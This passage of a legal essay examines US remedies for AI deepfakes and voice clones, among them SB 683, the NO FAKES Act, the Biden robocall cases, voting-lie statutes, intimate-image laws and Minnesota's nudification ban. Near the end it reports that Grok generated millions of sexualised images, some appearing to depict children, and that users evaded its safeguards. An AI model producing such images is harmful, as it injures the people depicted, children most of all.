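### Court orders and prior restraints

A victim who can identify the person behind a clone may ask a judge to stop them. California made this easier with SB 683, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Venable's *California's Updated Right of Publicity Statute Provides Increased Protection and Expedited Relief* explains that section 3344 of the Civil Code now expressly lets plaintiffs seek temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions. A defendant who receives a restraining order must stop or recall the use within two business days, unless the judge sets a different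 time. Judges could already grant such orders under general rules, so SB 683 mainly adds a clear statutory basis and the deadline.

SB 683 would help Ruth get a court order against the car dealer who used a clone of her voice in an advertisement, if she can show that she is likely to win her case. The order would bind the dealer but not a website where someone else had posted a copy. SB 683 would not help with the fake confession, because section 3344 covers only products, advertising and sales.

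The rule against prior restraints limits what a judge can order before trial. The Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints are unconstitutional, although it has suggested that the rule may not apply to advertising. *Garcia v. Google* (2015) shows how strictly courts apply the rule to other speech. Cindy Lee Garcia had acted in what she thought was an adventure film. The producer used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, dubbing her lines so that she seemed to insult the Prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats. A Ninth Circuit panel ordered Google to take the film off YouTube, but a larger panel of the court reversed the order fifteen months later. It held that her copyright claim was weak and that the order had suppressed a politically important film.

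Garcia's injury was much like a cloning victim's, since viewers heard her say words she had never spoken. She sued under copyright law, and a judge might be more receptive to a likeness claim. But the public would still have had an interest in seeing a film that had provoked an international crisis.

A judge has more freedom to restrict speech after a trial. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), California's Supreme Court allowed an order against repeating statements that a trial court had already found defamatory. For Ruth, such an order would come long after the election.

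The NO FAKES Act's notice procedure formally avoids the rule against prior restraints because a private company removes the clip without a court order. Ruth could get the clip removed by sending an email, even if a court might refuse to order its removal before trial. This makes the procedure valuable to victims, but it is also why critics distrust it.

### Do notice systems reward deletion?

Congress modelled the procedure on the copyright one, which has been in force since 1998 and provides most of the evidence about how people use such systems. In September 2023 a public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three copyright notices against fifteen videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists. The videos were short excerpts from city government meetings. YouTube removed them and temporarily disabled the group's account days before a local election.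 Channel 781 sued the station for sending false notices and lost, according to the EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*. The EFF, which represented the group, plans to appeal.

CCIA reports that users disputed fewer than 1% of automated copyright claims but won up to 60% of those disputes. People with strong cases are the most likely to object, so the 60% figure doesn't show that most claims are wrong. But the two figures together suggest that many users with valid objections never raise them. CCIA also notes that one company classed as abusive more than 6% of the removal requests it received through a public web form in 2024.

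CCIA's cost estimate is less convincing. It puts compliance for a hypothetical start-up with 10 million files at $1.14 million a year, plus $500,000 to fingerprint its existing files. But the bill requires matching only for files that users upload after a notice, and a simple hash costs almost nothing to calculate. The cost of paying staff to read notices is harder to avoid, and it would burden small sites most.

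CCIA was writing about the 2025 version, before the sponsors added the counter-notice. The current bill's penalty for a false notice is at least $25,000, which is stronger than copyright law's penalty, which has no minimum. In criticizing an earlier draft, the EFF complained that some courts punish a false copyright notice only if the sender knew it was false. Under the current bill, a sender who never considered in good faith whether the clip was satire is also liable. A campaign that automatically reported every unflattering video would run a serious risk of liability.

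A politician who considers a parody and sincerely but wrongly decides that it isn't satire does not face the penalty. The penalty also applies to false counter-notices, and $25,000 would frighten an amateur comedian much more than a Senate campaign. To file a counter-notice, the comedian has to find a notary and give an address to the person they mocked, while the politician needs only an electronic signature to file a notice.

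These safeguards also barely change the platform's incentives, because the bill still doesn't penalize it for deleting a lawful clip. A platform that correctly restores a clip stays protected but gains little by doing so. Copyright law gives platforms a slightly stronger reason to restore material, because a platform that ignores a valid counter-notice can lose its protection against claims by the user who posted the material.

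Congress could go further and require restoration after 14 days if nobody sues. That would help the comedian, but also a liar willing to sign a false counter-notice. Ruth would have two weeks during a campaign to find a lawyer and file a federal lawsuit, or the fake confession would go back up before the vote.

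## Which harms need a rule aimed at speech?

Every remedy in the NO FAKES Act depends on the person whose voice or face someone copied. So Ruth, the candidate for mayor, could act against a fake recording of herself, but a voter who believed it and stayed home could not.

A fake can mislead voters even if the candidate approves of it. Suppose Ruth's campaign releases an AI video of her filling sandbags during a flood, when she was actually on holiday. Her consent defeats any likeness claim, however many people the video misleads. California's AB 2839 would have allowed the video only with a label. Campaigns already use AI to imitate their own candidates. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots trained to sound like the candidate that hold text conversations with voters.

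Some fakes copy no real person. A campaign could generate a fictional nurse who describes patients dying in a corridor, or it could fake an event. *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, from the free-speech group FIRE, mentions a crude but very popular deepfake of thousands of football fans waving a giant Palestinian flag. FIRE argues that such fakes often spread because people enjoy them, not because they believe them, and that fraud and defamation law can deal with the harmful ones.

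That argument works for Ruth, who can sue for defamation, but not for the voter. FIRE itself says fraud generally means deceiving someone into giving up money or something else of material value, and a vote is neither. The gap may still be smaller than legislators feared. FIRE wrote in October 2024 that there was no evidence AI disinformation had changed voters' habits that year.

### The New Hampshire robocall

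On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated phone calls to likely Democratic voters used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs. The calls displayed a phone number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic chair, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer told investigators that he chose the number deliberately. He had worked for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger, but said he acted to warn people about AI.

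The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on the content of the call, so Kramer would have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), the agency did not accuse him of breaking the separate restrictions on robocalls. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

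New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for the deception itself, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Kramer had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll. The national party had not approved its date, and Biden was not on the ballot. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is unclear whether this argument persuaded them.

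The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer in a civil case under four laws. He never responded, so the court treated their allegations as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc found him liable under all four. His acquittal did not matter, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and needed less proof.

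The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial voice without the recipient's consent, and it entitled each voter to $500. Two New Hampshire election laws added $1,000 each, one because the message did not identify who was behind it and the other because it misrepresented where the call came from. Saint-Marc tripled the total to $7,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. The fourth law, the Voting Rights Act, prohibits attempts to intimidate or coerce voters. Saint-Marc accepted that the call was such an attempt, but only assumed that private people may sue under that part of the Act.

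All three voters had realised the call was fake, and all had voted. They would have had no fraud claim, since they had not relied on the lie, and no likeness claim, since the cloned voice was Biden's. They won because the telephone and election laws set fixed damages for receiving an unlawful call.

The district judge entered judgment on 21 November 2025 and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC. Two other companies that helped send the calls accepted in a settlement that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters.

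The restriction on artificial voices in phone calls requires the listener's consent, which a likeness right cannot do. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that the restriction covers AI voices. Ruth's campaign therefore generally may not send even an authorised clone of her voice to a mobile phone unless the phone's owner has agreed. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), people who wanted to make political robocalls challenged the rule. The Supreme Court struck out an exception for calls collecting government debts, because it favoured one kind of speech, and left the general ban in force.

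In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let it make AI-voice calls to mobile phones without consent before the midterms. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

### Lies about how to vote

When Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, he suggested narrower rules that might stand. He said the state could have limited the law to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation.

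States have tried the first kind of rule. Virginia makes it a crime to knowingly give registered voters false information about the date, time or place of an election with intent to impede their voting. Michigan's highest court created a similar rule while saving an older law.

Before the 2020 election, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl arranged a robocall to people in the Detroit area. A woman who gave her name as Tamika Taylor, from a "civil rights organization", said that police would use mail voters' personal details to track down old warrants and that credit card companies would use them to collect debts. The call did not imitate a candidate, so no candidate had a likeness claim. Prosecutors charged the two men under a statute against influencing or deterring voters by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device".

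In *People v Burkman* (2024), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that the last phrase was too broad because it could reach ordinary campaign speeches and flyers. Instead of striking it down, the majority limited how it applies to speech. Prosecutors must now show that the speech was intentionally false, related to voting requirements or procedures, and was intended to deter or influence a vote. Two of the seven justices thought the majority had in effect rewritten the statute.

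The case then returned to a lower court, which had to decide whether the call was about voting procedures. Judge Anica Letica's majority opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v John Macauley Burkman* (2024) let the charges proceed. Judge James Redford (2024) dissented because he thought the call concerned the consequences of voting, not its procedures. The ACLU of Michigan had argued in a brief that states may also punish intentional lies about the legal consequences of voting if the speaker's purpose is to disenfranchise people. Burkman and Wohl eventually pleaded no contest and received a year's probation (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case*, 2025), so no jury has applied the rule to their call.

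The line between procedures and consequences could decide a case like the Biden call. The recording gave the right date and never said outright that a person who voted in the primary could not vote again in November, though prosecutors argued that it implied this. Under a rule like Michigan's, a jury could convict only if it heard "save your vote" as a false statement about eligibility rather than as bad tactical advice.

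Mendez's other suggestion, a rule that requires actual interference, would be harder to use. No state appears to have adopted it as its test for deepfakes. Prosecutors would have to find someone who stayed home because of the call, but the three voters who sued Kramer had all gone to the polls. Michigan's rule requires only an attempt.

Federal prosecutors have also struggled to prosecute lies about voting. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images with the false message that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to violate people's right to vote, but the Second Circuit overturned the verdict in July 2025 because the government had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. A statute aimed directly at the lie would not have required proof of a conspiracy.

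### Why laws on intimate images survived

State courts have upheld another group of speech laws, which prohibit sharing sexual images of someone without their consent. The main cases all involved real images.

*State v. VanBuren* (2018) arose after a woman sent a man nude pictures of herself through Facebook. Rebekah VanBuren, who had been in a relationship with him, got into his account, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the woman. Vermont's law covered people who knowingly disclosed such an image without consent and with intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person in it. It also required that the disclosure would harm a reasonable person.

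Vermont's Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing sexual images without consent. It declined to treat these images as a new category of unprotected speech and applied strict scrutiny, the test that California's election deepfake law, AB 2839, later failed. The court reasoned that the images contribute almost nothing to public debate, and that governments have long protected other private information, such as medical records. The statute also exempted disclosures in the public interest and images of people who had no reasonable expectation of privacy. In 2019 the court dismissed the charge against the defendant, Rebekah VanBuren, because the state had not shown that the woman pictured could reasonably expect the recipient to keep the images private.

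Illinois's law was broader because it did not require intent to harm. In *People v. Austin* (2019), Bethany Austin found nude pictures that a neighbour had sent to her fiancé. After the engagement ended, he told his family that she was crazy and had stopped cooking and doing chores. She sent them a letter giving her side of the story and enclosed the pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two. It saw the law as protecting privacy, since the same picture was lawful if the person in it consented, and therefore applied a lighter test than strict scrutiny. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down because it did not require malice. Austin's case gives their objection some force, because she was answering an attack on her own character.

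Minnesota's Supreme Court returned to strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020) and still upheld the state's law. Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, found a video of her having sex with another man, and threatened to release it. She and dozens of other people later received a screenshot. The court relied on the law's limits, including its requirement of an expectation of privacy and its exemption for matters of public interest. Indiana's Supreme Court and Texas's highest criminal court have since upheld similar laws.

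The Illinois court also considered private lawsuits and copyright claims an inadequate substitute for a criminal law. Mendez considered such remedies adequate against deepfakes in California. Part of the difference is that a satirist loses a great deal under a broad ban on political fakes, whereas few people lose anything of public value when they cannot publish a naked picture of a stranger.

These rulings do not automatically cover AI fakes, because they rest on privacy and a fake image discloses no private fact. A state that bans sexual fakes must rely more on the victim's dignity, an interest that courts have not often weighed against free speech. Extending the rulings to fakes is probably sound anyway, since a realistic fake humiliates its victim much as a real image does, even with a warning label, and adds even less to public knowledge.

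### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

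Platforms had a further year to prepare for the removal duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026. Services that host users' posts must now give people a way to report such images, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) reproduces advice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to tell the agency if a platform misses the deadline. Victims cannot sue the platform under the Act. Because it is a later federal law, the Act is less exposed to a Section 230 defence than California's removal law was.

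So far the FTC has mostly warned and educated. In May 2026 it sent letters to a dozen websites urging them to comply, and its *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announced a December session for librarians. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act's removal duty is constitutional.

The removal duty is easier to challenge than the criminal offence, partly because it does not repeat the offence's exemption for matters of public concern. In July 2025 the cartoon *South Park* broadcast a realistic AI video of a naked President Trump walking through a desert. Prosecutors would struggle to treat that clip as a crime, but if a user posted it, Trump could ask the platform to remove it. He had told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the law himself. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, but it gives users no formal way to object and sets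 no penalty for false requests. The NO FAKES Act provides for both objections and penalties.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Take It Down Act applies to people who publish fake nudes and platforms that host them. A Minnesota law, enacted on 7 May 2026 with one vote against it in the legislature, also prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users make such images. It covers realistic pictures that add an intimate body part not shown in the original photo of an identifiable person. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

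The law was largely a response to Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after it gained an image-editing feature, including 23,000 that seemed to show children. xAI says Grok now has strict safeguards, and the company has begun suing users who evade them.

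xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state may ban the distribution of AI nudes without consent. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, set out its objections. xAI argued that the law covers images the person agreed to or even made, defines intimate parts so broadly that it includes what people routinely show in public, and gives no protection to companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse.

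Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI's delay of nearly three months before suing suggested it did not fear irreparable harm, and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not need to decide whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

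The order is a bad sign for Minnesota because judges normally consider whether the challenger is likely to win before granting an injunction during an appeal, but it is not a ruling on the First Amendment. xAI's objections are serious. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, condemned nudification apps and Musk's promotion of Grok but still called the law xAI is challenging "ridiculously overbroad". In February the same court refused to block the state's election deepfake law because Mary Franson had delayed for 16 months.

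Texas offers a more defensible model. Its 2025 law makes the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew that the person shown had not consented, or failed to remove the image promptly after learning of it. The law does not cover the consensual pictures on which xAI's best argument depends. Its weakness is that a victim may find out only after the image exists, whereas Minnesota wanted to prevent the image from being made.

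### What the surviving rules share

The rules that courts have upheld don't require anyone to predict how a message will affect an election. A voter who hears the wrong polling date, or a woman whose naked picture appears online, has suffered a definite harm. AB 2839 instead required a judgment about a candidate's "electoral prospects".

These rules also apply equally to a candidate's supporters and opponents. Michigan's rule covers a false polling date whichever party it helps, and the caller ID law applies whatever the message. The intimate-image laws exempt matters of public concern. Most of the rules require knowledge or intent, and Illinois's law lost two votes because it departed from that pattern.

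Consent plays a different role in each case. Publishing an intimate image is lawful if the person shown agrees to it, so those laws resemble a likeness right that prosecutors enforce. The robocall rule depends on the listener's consent. Consent makes no difference for lies about voting procedure, so Ruth could not lawfully authorise a clone of herself to announce the wrong polling day.

None of these rules would cover Ruth's sandbag video or the invented nurse. A faked video of a fire at a polling station might fall under Michigan's rule because it implies that people cannot vote there. A faked video of a rally crowd would not, and the rival campaign would have to respond with real footage.
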